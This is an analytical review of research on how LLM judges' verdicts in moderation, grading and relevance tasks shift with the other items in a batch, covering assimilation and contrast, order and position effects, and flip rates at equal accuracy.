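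The rise in the hit rate is a real change in behaviour. If it came from a lower threshold, the false-alarm rate should have risen too. Ghorbanpour and Fraser do not report that rate, but their other results put rough limits on it.

A model that flags exactly as many sentences as are harmful makes one false alarm for every miss. If 10 of 200 sentences are harmful, it can wrongly flag at most 10 of the 190 harmless ones, or about 5%. If 100 are harmful, it could wrongly flag all 100 harmless ones. Llama caught a smaller share of hate speech in lists than the roughly 90% it caught in single sentences. With 100 harmful sentences in the list, it must therefore have missed more than about 10 and wrongly flagged as many harmless ones.

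By this estimate, the false-alarm rate at least doubled between the mildest lists and the most harmful ones. Both rates rose together, so Llama lowered its threshold as harm became more common, which is assimilation. The estimate assumes that the number of sentences Llama flagged almost exactly matched the number that were harmful. If Llama had flagged 20 sentences in the mild list instead of 10, its false-alarm rate there could also have been about 10%, and the case for a lower threshold would be much weaker.

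The flagged share followed the true share closely, which is hard to explain if the judges were filling a fixed quota or judging by rank.

The models may still have been responding to their own output and not to the mix of sentences. They answered by listing the numbers of the sentences they flagged, so each flagged sentence made the list longer and harmless ones added nothing. A model that has just written 15 numbers may be more likely to write a sixteenth. This would still be assimilation, but towards the model's own verdicts, and it might disappear if the model had to write "harmful" or "harmless" for every sentence.

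Another experiment in the paper kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. The hit rate fell, as one would expect if the models became stricter. But the lists also became longer, and a model may overlook a few harmful sentences in a long list. The position of the harmful sentences mattered too. In lists of 1,500 tokens with a quarter of the sentences harmful, Llama found the most when they were all in the first third and the fewest when they were in the last third.

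It is also unclear whether verdicts on borderline items changed most, because Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists with different shares of harmful sentences contained both open abuse and implied harm, and they report the results for the two together. Implied harm is harder to recognise. When Qwen judged sentences one at a time in a balanced sample, it caught 87% of the openly offensive ones and 59% of those that only implied harm.

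In an earlier study of moderation, *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label online forum posts for violent language, with between 10 and 200 posts in each prompt. They found that batch size significantly affected the model's sensitivity to violent language.

However, changing the batch size doesn't change the expected mix. About 16% of the posts were violent, so random batches of any size would average about 16% violent posts, but the share would vary less between larger batches. Nearly one in five batches of 10 would contain no violent posts, while a batch of 200 would nearly always contain between 20 and 42. The study is an early sign that the rest of the batch matters, but it doesn't show whether a violent batch makes GPT-4 stricter or more lenient.

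### Do earlier verdicts pull later ones along?

If models copy the common answer, a run of earlier verdicts should be enough to influence the next one. Models react to an earlier verdict on the same item. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight models gave lower scores to a fixed set of 20 texts when the prompt included details of a previous evaluation. In a batch, however, the earlier verdicts are on other items, so they are not supposed to be evidence about the next one.

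Sid-Ali Temkit tested how earlier items and verdicts influence a model's judgments in *AMEL*, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items alone and after a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items and verdicts, of which 90%, 50% or 10% of the verdicts were "no". Each model gave ten answers in every condition.

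The earlier verdicts were correct and concerned clear-cut items, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts was also a history of mostly bad code, comments or meals. Temkit's experiment therefore measures the net effect of the two influences in Wilson's equation, past items and past answers. That net effect could be weak because two strong influences nearly cancel.

The verdict flipped in 15.3% of cells, where a cell is one item judged by one model after a history of one kind and length. Some of these flips are due to chance, because Temkit used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. An evenly balanced item can get six "yes" answers in one set of ten and four in the next.

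Verdicts shifted most on items for which a model's ten answers had disagreed when it judged them alone. The average shift was 0.36 standard deviations for the most uncertain items, compared with 0.15 for items on which all ten answers had agreed. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Larger models' verdicts also shifted, but by less. The average shift was 12 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

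These sizes depend somewhat on how Temkit sorted the answers into "yes" and "no". The first version of the sorting program put too many answers under "no", and correcting it moved 1,643 of them to "yes". About 7% of the answers still fit neither category, and the share is higher for items judged alone than for items with a history. If each unclear answer were counted as "yes" or "no", whichever most reduced the effect, the overall shift would fall from 0.17 to about 0.03 standard deviations.

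### The direction of the effect in *AMEL*

Temkit concludes that models follow the history, so that a run of "no" verdicts makes another "no" more likely. The published scores do not clearly support this. Each score is the change in the probability of a target answer, compared with judging the item alone. The target is "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories and "no" after mostly-"no" or balanced ones. A positive score after a mostly-"yes" or mostly-"no" history should therefore mean that the model followed it. But the average score after mostly-"no" histories is negative, so by this formula "no" became less likely.

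Temkit's main conclusions make more sense if the scores measure the change in "yes" after every kind of history. The table shows what each reading implies, in percentage points.

| History | Average score | Change in "yes" by the printed formula | Change in "yes" if the score always measures "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 | −11.3 |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 | −10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 | +5.3 |

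Under the printed formula, any history makes a model more lenient, and a history of bad items makes it the most lenient. The difference between the two lopsided histories is a contrast effect of 6 points. For ambiguous items, Temkit's regression implies that approvals rise by 20.7 points after a mostly-"no" history, 16.1 after a balanced one and 3.9 after a mostly-"yes" one, a contrast effect of nearly 17 points. Under the other reading, the models follow the history, and the overall gap of 16.6 points between the lopsided histories is assimilation.

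Temkit gives negative scores two opposite meanings. In the abstract, a negative overall average is a sign that models follow the history, and a heat map caption describes negative scores as conforming. Temkit also calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because the model's average score is positive. But a passage about assimilation and contrast defines a negative score as resistance to the history, which matches the formula.

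Some of the paper's details allow a check, and they favour the formula. For example, the paper lists GPT-4.1 Nano's raw counts for five forum comments. When the model judged "This product is a total waste of money. I want my refund NOW" alone, it called the comment inappropriate ten times out of ten. After ten turns of mostly "no", it called the comment appropriate ten times out of ten. Temkit gives this change a score of −1.00, as the formula requires. The other four comments show the same reversal, although Temkit chose all five because their scores were extreme.

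Another check uses the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the first word of its answer, which doesn't depend on the score. For GPT-4.1 Nano on code review, this probability averaged 0.13 without a history and rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. If the model had simply copied the more common verdict in the history, the probability would have fallen after the mostly-"no" ones.

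Temkit also repeated part of the code-review test at lower temperatures, which make a model's answers less variable. The average score after mostly-"no" histories was −0.281. If this were a change in the rate of "yes" answers, approvals would have had to fall by 28 percentage points from a starting level of about 13%. A lower temperature could have raised the starting level somewhat, but not to 28%.

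All three checks concern GPT-4.1 Nano, so the direction of the effect remains uncertain for the other eleven models. If the same program calculated every score, contrast is the more likely interpretation of the whole experiment, and *AMEL* would support the previous view. For now, Temkit's finding on the size of the effect stands, but the direction is unresolved. Temkit has released the answers, and counting the "yes" verdicts in each condition would establish the direction.

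### Does interleaving good and bad items help?

The uncertainty about direction also affects Temkit's advice to mix good and bad items if a fresh prompt for each item is too expensive. This advice rests on an experiment in which three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their earlier verdicts in view. In one condition, the items ran from good to ambiguous to bad. In the other, good and bad items alternated.

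In the sorted order, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. The clearly bad items began at about that point, and the models should have rejected those in any order. The rise could also have happened because the models' earlier "no" verdicts made them more likely to reject later items. Temkit acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations.

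Interleaving produced no significant drift over the conversation, but the average score was 11.6 points away from the fresh-prompt baseline, compared with 1.5 points in the sorted order. The gap in the sorted order may be small only because opposite shifts early and late in the conversation cancelled out.

The larger shift is less surprising given that even a balanced history moved verdicts by 10 points in the main experiment. That effect also makes a separate test of position harder to interpret. Temkit placed five turns of mostly "no" verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 turns. The scores were almost the same in all three cases (between −0.36 and −0.39), and Temkit infers that five skewed turns are enough wherever they occur. However, the other 45 turns were balanced, and they may have caused most of the shift.

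## The view that other items matter, but mostly through order and position

On this view, the other comments in a batch change a model judge's verdicts, but the share of abusive ones explains little of the change. The verdict on a borderline comment depends more on which comments come just before it and on its position in the list. The effect would then be largely arbitrary, because two batches with the same mix could produce different verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from Xie and Alanwar, who varied the order, the position and the choice of the other items separately.

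### One answer in three batches

In one of their examples, a student answered a science question about how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," and a human grader marked this correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also marked it correct when given the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches of 25 answers, the model marked it partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85. In a third batch, it marked the answer correct, with a probability of 1.00.

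The margins in these cases were too large for a rounding error to change the verdict. In the first batch, the grade stayed the same when the researchers renamed the item labels or reworded the instruction. They also told the model in the prompt that each answer is graded on its own.

Xie and Alanwar repeated the comparison with 2,000 items in each of three tasks. In the harm task, models rated social-media comments from 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous). A rating of 2 or more, for insults or harassment aimed at a person, counted as a flag. In the grading task, the decision was whether a student's answer was correct. In the third task, models predicted a Yelp customer's star rating from the text of the review, and the decision was whether the rating was at least four. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters did all three tasks, and four with 14 to 32 billion did the first two. The models always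 chose their most probable output, so random sampling could not change a verdict.

Each model judged every item alone and in three independent random divisions of the 2,000 items into batches of 25. As baselines, the researchers kept one division fixed and changed only things that shouldn't matter. They renamed the labels, reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time to measure numerical noise.

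### How many decisions changed

The table shows the percentage of decisions that differed between two random divisions, next to the largest change from any baseline.

| Model | Harm, new batch | Harm, baseline | Grading, new batch | Grading, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 |
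| GLM-4-9B | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 |

A new batch changed 11–22% of decisions for the smaller models and 6–15% for the larger ones, although accuracy against human labels hardly changed. Numerical noise alone changed at most 2.1% of the smaller models' decisions. Larger models were generally steadier, but Qwen3-32B changed about as many of its harm decisions as Qwen3-8B did.

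On star ratings, putting reviews in a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions. The predicted rating changed for 16–21% of reviews, but about four in five of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the four-star line. Most reviews make the customer's opinion obvious, so few are borderline.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to which items are borderline. On harm and grading, the flip rate was 14–38% for items the model had judged with low confidence when presented alone, and 6–21% for items it had judged with high confidence, like the student's answer. Smaller batches reduced verdict changes only a little. With five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from single-item evaluation, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

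A study that uses only one order will miss most of these changes. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) compared batches of up to 1,000 texts but kept the texts in one shuffled order, so its main comparison can't show how many labels a different order would have changed.

The effect of batching on the number of comments flagged also varied by model. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments when judging them one at a time and 31% in batches, while GLM-4-9B flagged 48% either way. In an earlier sample of comments targeting a racial group, batching lowered Gemma's share from 58% to 35% and raised GLM's from 49% to 55%.

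*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar difference between models when a judge applies several criteria in one prompt instead of one at a time. Qwen2.5-3B became more permissive, by an amount that varied with a criterion's position in the list, while the effect on GPT-OSS-20B was smaller. If batching itself can shift two models in opposite directions, comparing batches with single items provides only weak evidence about the effect of the mix.

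### Separating order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes at once which other items share the batch (membership), the sequence in which they appear (order), and the position of the judged item (slot). To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar built three more versions of each batch. If a comment was 13th in its original batch, for example, one version kept it 13th and shuffled most of the others. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's harm decisions changed in each version.

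| New version of the batch | What changes | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same slot, same items, others shuffled | Order | 9.3% |
| Same items, all shuffled | Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Same slot, 24 new items | Order and membership | 13.0% |
| New random batch | Order, slot and membership | 14.9% |

Shuffling the whole batch changes everything except membership, so membership accounts for 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points, or about 14% of the flips. Replacing the other items but keeping the judged comment in its slot changes everything except the slot, which therefore accounts for 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The other 10.9 points come from order and from any interaction between slot and membership, such as a neighbour that affects the verdict only when the judged comment is near the end.

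This works because half the flip rate equals the variance that the changed factors add to the yes-or-no decision, and variances can be split into parts that add up:

½ × flip rate = order + slot + membership + interaction

The 9.3% in the first row slightly understates the role of order, because the researchers fixed only five slots for that test and one of them was the first, where decisions are unusually stable. With each slot weighted as in a random batch, order accounts for 69% of Qwen3-8B's flips and the interaction for 4%. Across the five smaller models, order accounts for 62–80% of the flips on harm and grading, and membership for 0–14%.

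Flip rates depend on how many items are near the threshold, so Xie and Alanwar also estimated the shares for the underlying score that a judge would compare with its threshold. Order still accounted for the largest share of the variation between batches (0.42 to 0.69), followed by slot (0.09 to 0.32). The estimates for membership were imprecise at first, so the researchers had each model judge the same batches in nine different orders. The estimated main effect of membership was then 0.11 to 0.22, clearly above zero for every model on both tasks.

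Much of the order effect seems to depend on the verdicts the model has already written. Shuffling the rest of the batch changed only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other four slots tested. A comment in the first slot gets its verdict before the model has written any others.

### Why small shifts in the score change many decisions

These flip rates don't require large changes in the model's assessment of an item. Suppose a judge flags everything above the median score, and let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is

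flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

If the batch contributes 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions change, and if it contributes 10%, 14.4% change. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of this share, D. Variance is measured in squared units, so a batch that contributes 1% of it typically shifts a score by a tenth of the scores' overall spread. That shift changes the verdict on items within about that distance of the threshold, and the number of such items grows roughly in proportion to the distance.

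For the smaller models on harm and grading, D was between 0.06 and 0.24. For Qwen3-8B on harm, it was about 0.12, which gives a flip rate of about 16% by this formula. Membership accounted for an average of 17% of that variance in the nine-order runs. If the same share applied here, membership alone would contribute about 2% of the variance in scores. That would still flip about 6% of decisions, so a small share of the variance can matter a good deal in practice.

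The general version of the formula covers thresholds away from the median. If a judge flags only 5% of comments and D is 10%, it gives different verdicts in two batches on about 3.6% of comments. This is a quarter of the flip rate at the median, but over a third of the comments flagged in one batch would pass in the other. A moderator who checks only the overall flip rate could overlook this.

### Membership is not prevalence

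Membership covers every difference between batches in the items they contain. One batch may have longer comments, more sarcasm, more comments about football or one unusually vivid threat. The share of harmful comments is one such difference, so in this experiment it can explain at most the part that Xie and Alanwar attribute to membership, plus the interaction between membership and slot.

However, that limit applies only to the mixes tested, and random batches don't differ much in their mix. If half of all comments are harmful, the harmful share among 24 random neighbours is usually between 40% and 60%, and rarely below 30% or above 70%. None of these batches resembles the queue of a friendly forum, where few comments are harmful.

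A rough calculation with the figures for Qwen3-8B shows that the small membership share is compatible with a substantial effect of a lopsided mix, in either direction. Membership typically shifts a score by about 0.14 standard deviations, while the share of harmful neighbours typically varies by 10 percentage points. If the whole membership effect came from that share of harmful neighbours and grew in proportion to it, a fall from 50% harmful to 5% would shift scores by about 0.63 standard deviations and change the verdict on roughly a quarter of the comments. If the share of harmful neighbours explained only a tenth of the membership variance, the same fall would still change about 8% of verdicts.

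The order effect may also include some influence of the mix. One order might put five threats directly before the borderline comment, while another puts five friendly remarks there. The whole batch has the same mix both times, so the decomposition attributes any difference in verdicts to order. In Wilson's model of people judging dots, recent items count most, and a judge that worked the same way would produce this kind of order effect. Xie and Alanwar do not report whether verdicts depend on how harmful the preceding few comments were.

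### Order effects in search results and ranked responses

Research on search engines confirms that order matters. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 search results per query, 20 to a prompt, and kept the results that scored above a fixed cut-off. They shuffled the results ten times and compared the sets they kept two at a time, dividing the number of results in both sets by the number in at least one.

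This overlap was 0.44 for an unmodified Qwen3-4B and between 0.66 and 0.84 for five versions trained in different ways, although those five ranked results about equally well. For GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, it was 0.71. The trained model with the highest overlap reached 0.98 when the order stayed the same, so numerical noise explains little of the difference between its results when the order changed.

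Shuffling 100 results also changes which 20 share a prompt, so this test mixes the effects of order and membership. Two other tests in the paper keep the membership fixed. In one, a model scored ten passages in a single prompt, and a second model answered a question using the five with the highest scores. Reordering the passages changed the answer in 22% of comparisons when Qwen3-4B did the scoring and in 9% when GPT-5.4 did.

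In the other test, Qwen3-4B scored four responses to the same request, again in one prompt. Reordering the responses changed which one ranked first or last in 76% of comparisons. For 66% of the requests, the top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others.

Search software usually sorts results by a rough keyword score before a model sees them. If the first 20 go into one prompt and the next 20 into another, the prompts differ in how good their passages are. Frohmann and colleagues also tried distributing the results across the prompts one at a time, so that every prompt had a similar mix. The quality of the unmodified model's final ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.370 to 0.422. Reversing the sorted list did not help, so the problem was which passages shared a prompt.

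Frohmann and colleagues explain that with sorted prompts, the same grade stands for different levels of relevance in different prompts. Either contrast or assimilation could produce this. Contrast would lower scores in the good prompts and raise them in the poor ones, pulling the final ranking away from the keyword ranking, while assimilation would pull the two rankings together. The rankings agreed only marginally more than after random shuffling. The unmodified model also tended to score early passages too high, which would increase the agreement and could hide some contrast. The experiment is good evidence that the mix can matter, but it doesn't establish whether the effect is contrast or assimilation.

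Position effects also vary across models. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), models chose between texts in three tasks. A model called Jev favoured the second text in all three, Clef showed almost no preference for either position, and Perplexity favoured different positions in different tasks.

### Editing the model's earlier verdicts

To find out how the other items influence a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped each of the five smaller models just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited the preceding text, and recorded the verdict the model would then give. They did this for 200 items per task, placing each item 13th and then last in a batch of 25.

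On the harm and grading tasks, replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the other items' texts while keeping the original verdicts changed 9–26%. Both the texts and the model's earlier verdicts on them therefore seem to matter.

These percentages probably overstate the natural effect of each, because swapping only the texts or only the verdicts leaves verdicts attached to the wrong texts. When the researchers swapped both together, 9–22% of decisions changed, fewer than with either swap alone in seven of the ten combinations of model and task. Mismatched texts and verdicts also tended to make the models less certain.

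Other edits come closer to changing the prevalence. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level, where possible, changed 8–54% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar do not report the direction of these changes, but it can be inferred from some of the more extreme edits. Qwen3-4B flagged about 60% of comments in batches. When the researchers set all its earlier verdicts to "safe", 62% of its decisions changed. Only about 40% of the comments were originally unflagged, so at least 22% of decisions must have changed from flagged to unflagged.

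Gemma-4-E4B flagged about 31% of comments in batches, and setting all its earlier verdicts to the most harmful level changed 54% of its decisions. If the 200 comments resemble the full sample, at least 23% of decisions must therefore have changed from unflagged to flagged, and in both cases the new verdicts moved towards the edited ones.

This is assimilation, but the models don't seem to have simply repeated the most common verdict. Another edit replaced the text of all the other comments with dashes. That changed 15% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when its earlier verdicts stayed as they were, and 13% when they were all set to "safe". Without the comments' text, a long run of "safe" verdicts had little or no additional effect.

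A likely explanation is that the model treats earlier comments and verdicts as examples of the standard. If a vicious insult was rated "safe", a milder one should be safe too. It's also possible that the model ignored the verdicts on dashes because they were obviously empty. If the first explanation is right, a run of "safe" verdicts on friendly comments would have much less influence, because those verdicts fit the comments and don't suggest a lenient standard. The edits therefore don't show that friendly batches make a judge more lenient.

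### A test with friendly or harmful neighbours

The closest thing to a direct test of prevalence is in an appendix by Xie and Alanwar, which describes their earlier work on a moderation system for Chinese video comments. The system used Jev, with 16 comments per request. On two public test sets, regrouping the comments by topic changed 6.7% and 8.7% of decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%. Jev judges each comment separately with the others in view, so it has no earlier verdicts to follow, and the influence must come from the text of the other comments.

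The researchers then took 144 comments that were borderline for Jev and placed them in batches of 16 with either benign or harmful neighbours. They tried several slots and sets of neighbours, and also ran the test on the five smaller open models. They report that the other comments influenced all the models except GLM-4-9B, whose ratings rarely reached the threshold even though its probabilities changed. For Jev and three of the open models, 10–24% of decisions still differed from single-item evaluation after they averaged the results of six batches.

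Xie and Alanwar do not report whether the models flagged a comment more often among benign neighbours or among harmful ones. The 10–24% figure comes from comparing batches with single items, so it may partly reflect batching itself and not the mix. They have not released the data from this study. They mention a similar design with English comments, in which the neighbours included comments that every annotator had rated as hate speech and comments that none had, but they don't report its results.

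## The view that batching is harmless or improves judgement

Many people who use model judges think the other items in a batch have too little effect on individual verdicts to matter, because a judge that reads 25 comments at once agrees with human labels about as often as one that reads them one at a time. Some go further and argue that the other items improve judgement by giving the judge something to compare each item with. Both claims have good evidence, but nearly all of it consists of average scores, which can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change.

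### Large batches with little loss of accuracy

The broadest test is *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, in which eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba labelled 3,962 tweets about content moderation. The four tasks were to decide whether a tweet was relevant to the subject, assign it to one of six topics, and identify its attitude to moderation and to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The study measured the models' labels against those of two trained research assistants.

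Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy between single tweets and batches of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in a prompt. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27–36 points in batches of 250 or more, where the researchers' software also couldn't read many of their answers. Among the first six, accuracy fell most on relevance, and most of them lost 5–9 points on it at 1,000 tweets.

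The researchers estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on all four questions with a mid-priced model costs about $337 if each prompt contains one tweet and one question, and less than $50 if each prompt contains 25 tweets and all four questions. They also note that the human coders disagreed with each other on 6–21% of tweets, so a loss of under 2 points seems small compared with the error that social scientists already accept. The choice of model mattered more than batch size.

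Results for abstract screening are similar. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four models screen 790 references from a medical review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks, of which 93 were relevant. The models screened them in batches of 1 to 790, ten times at each size. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hit rate of at least 0.99 at every batch size except the largest, where it was 0.98. GPT-5 stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 in batches of 10 to 200 but returned no usable answers at 400. GPT-5 mini's hit rate fell from 0.99 at 100 references to 0.88 at 200 and 0.48 at 400.

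Gemini 2.5 Flash's hit rate rose with batch size, from 0.85 with single references to 0.95 in batches of 100 and 0.98 in batches of 200. The structure of the review may explain part of this improvement. Many of the relevant references were further reports of the same trials, and the models were instructed to include any reference to a study they had already included. A model can follow that instruction only if it is given the other references, so the verdicts in this task were meant to depend on one another.

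As in the tweet study, Fagerberg and colleagues kept their items in a single shuffled order, to avoid batches with an unusual share of relevant references. Their results therefore apply to well-shuffled batches. A moderator who batches comments by forum or by day will create the lopsided mixes they tried to avoid.

### When comparison helps

Several models in the tweet study also assigned topics more accurately in larger batches. The researchers suggest that seeing many tweets helps a model tell where one topic ends and another begins. But only 611 tweets had topic labels, so the results for the largest batches come from one or two prompts.

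*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at least one larger batch size was more accurate than one text per prompt in more than half of the prompt designs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study tried five batch sizes with each design. If batch size made no difference, one text per prompt would be the most accurate in only about a fifth of the designs.

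*BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave an early argument for why comparison should help. Human raters use both a written criterion and their impression of the other texts, but a judge that sees one text at a time has only the criterion. Suppose people rate two texts 2.2 and 1.8. A judge that sees them separately may give both a 2, because both roughly fit that description. If it sees them together, it can tell that the first is slightly better and score it higher, provided the scale allows decimals.

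In one method, a model reads ten texts, comments on all of them and then scores them. The software sorts the texts into new batches, repeats the process for five rounds and averages each text's scores. With a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the main judge, the correlation with human ratings was on average 6.5 points higher than for the best earlier methods, a relative gain of 10.5%. The cost was 36% lower, because the earlier model judges averaged twenty scores per text.

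The gain from batching depended on the mix of texts in each batch. On a set of conversational replies, the correlation was 0.75 when each batch contained texts of varied quality, 0.73 when the batches were random and 0.67 when each batch contained texts of similar quality. The last figure is slightly below the 0.68 reached by the best earlier method without worked examples, which scored texts one at a time.

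Yuan and colleagues also measured how far a batch's average score differed from the average that the same texts received over all five rounds. This "batch bias" was largest when the texts in a batch were similar in quality. The measure is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether good texts scored lower among other good ones. Contrast would produce this bias, but so would a standard that varies unpredictably between batches.

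### Why averaging over batches works

Comparison is only part of the explanation. The method also benefits from a mathematical property of averages:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the scores − variance of the scores

Suppose people rate a text 2.0, and a judge that sees it alone gives it 2.3 four times. The average is off by 0.3. If the judge instead sees the text in four different batches and gives it 1.7, 2.3, 2.3 and 1.7, each score is still off by 0.3, but the average is 2.0. The method therefore works partly because a text's score changes with the other texts in its batch, and averaging can't remove an error that all the batches share.

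Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, show how much of the gain comes from averaging. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro score search results from 0 to 3, one at a time or in batches, and averaged the scores from up to 15 passes. The table shows GPT-4o's NDCG@10 scores on legal searches with 90 passages per query. NDCG@10 compares the top ten passages with an ideal ranking, and 100 is a perfect score.

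| How the model saw the passages | 1 pass | 15 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| Batches of 30, the same every time | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| The same batches, in a new order every time | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| New random batches every time | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| All 90 together, in a new order every time | 29.0 | 45.1 |

In a single pass, judging passages in batches was no better than judging them one at a time. Repeating identical batches helped little more than repeating single-passage prompts. For GPT-4o, most of the advantage of batching appeared when the order of the passages changed between passes, and changing which passages were batched together added less than a point. For Nova Pro, changing which passages were batched together added about as much as changing their order.

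Across the three models, three datasets and two list lengths, judging passages in new random batches beat judging them singly in 8 of 18 comparisons after one pass and in 17 of 18 after fifteen. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet on the longer legal lists, where judging passages singly still scored higher, at 43.5 to 41.3. Putting all 90 passages in one prompt worked badly because the models' judgements barely separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the list.

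A judge that gives many items the same whole-number score can't rank them, and rating items together may simply break such ties. Xie and Alanwar found evidence of this in their four larger models. When these models rated comments one at a time, they put 36–52% of them on a single level of the five-level harm scale, compared with 21–39% in batches.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated harmful comments from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful comment scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Batching raised it by 0.011–0.057. But when the researchers averaged the five rating levels, weighted by each model's probabilities, which eliminated ties, batching changed AUROC by only −0.011 to +0.012. The models could already tell the comments apart nearly as well when rating them one at a time, but ties between whole-number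 ratings hid the differences.

### Judges that barely react to relevant context

Other research suggests that the rest of the prompt has too little effect on model judges' verdicts. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges whether users' requests to a language model were safe, then added short explanations of slang, local references or recent events. With these explanations added, the judges kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The explanations were more useful for 194 English requests containing terms or references too recent for most of the models' training data.

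The judges also responded too weakly to changes in policy. Under one new policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on sensitive subjects was unsafe. On average, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy hardly affected their accuracy under the original rules. When the researchers called the two classes "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety, the judges responded to the new rules more than twice as strongly, so they could follow the rules, but their training on what is safe interfered.

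A judge that keeps just over 70% of its verdicts still changes nearly 30%, so its adherence to its own standard doesn't rule out an effect from 24 neighbouring comments. Xie and Alanwar found flip rates of 11–22% on harm and grading, and their judges would look just as rigid if those results were reported as 78–89% of verdicts unchanged.

The changes are also concentrated in certain items. Alloula and colleagues found more of them on requests with rare words, about which the judges presumably had less information. Borderline comments in a batch are probably vulnerable for a similar reason, since the judge's verdicts on them are uncertain, while its verdicts on clear cases can stay the same.

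The kind of context matters too. A batch contains comparable items and the judge's own verdicts on them, whereas a note that explains a slang word contains neither. Editing either the items or the verdicts changed decisions in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. Other comments can also change a verdict just by shifting the point at which a rude comment counts as abusive, without making the judge treat a whole subject as safe.

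Alloula and colleagues call the judges robust to irrelevant context because swapping the explanations between requests hardly changed their overall scores. But irrelevant explanations did change some individual verdicts, and the judges whose verdicts changed most with relevant explanations also tended to be those whose verdicts changed most with irrelevant ones.

### How many verdicts can change at equal accuracy

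If two runs of a judge give different yes-or-no verdicts on an item, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. As Xie and Alanwar show, the flip rate between the runs is therefore

flip rate = e_A + e_B − 2 × e_AB

where e_A and e_B are the error rates of the two runs, and e_AB is the share of items that both get wrong.

Suppose two runs each get 250 of 1,000 comments wrong, and 180 of these errors are the same. Each run then has 70 errors of its own, so the verdicts differ on 140 comments, or 14%. We couldn't work this out from accuracy alone, because both runs would be 75% accurate whether they shared all their errors and no verdicts differed, or shared none and half differed.

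The comparison with human coders in the tweet study has the same weakness. The 6–21% disagreement includes every tweet that two people labelled differently, whereas the loss of under 2 points is a net figure, in which tweets the model newly got right cancel out those it newly got wrong. The study did not measure the flip rate between two batches, which is the proper counterpart to disagreement between two coders.

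High accuracy does limit the flip rate, because two runs can't differ on more items than they get wrong in total. In batches of 100, GPT-5 found 97% of the relevant references in Fagerberg and colleagues' review and rejected 98% of the others, so it made about 17 errors in 790. If it were equally accurate with the references batched differently, at most 34 verdicts could change, or about 4%. On a task this easy, the view that batching is harmless is largely right. Xie and Alanwar's models were also very accurate on star ratings, and similarly few of their verdicts changed.

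Harmful comments and students' answers were harder to judge. The five smaller models made errors on 20–38% of these items, so their flip rates could have been as low as 0 or as high as 41–74%. Batching changed their AUROC by only −0.033 to +0.010. A change that small would pass most validation checks, even though 11–22% of verdicts flipped.

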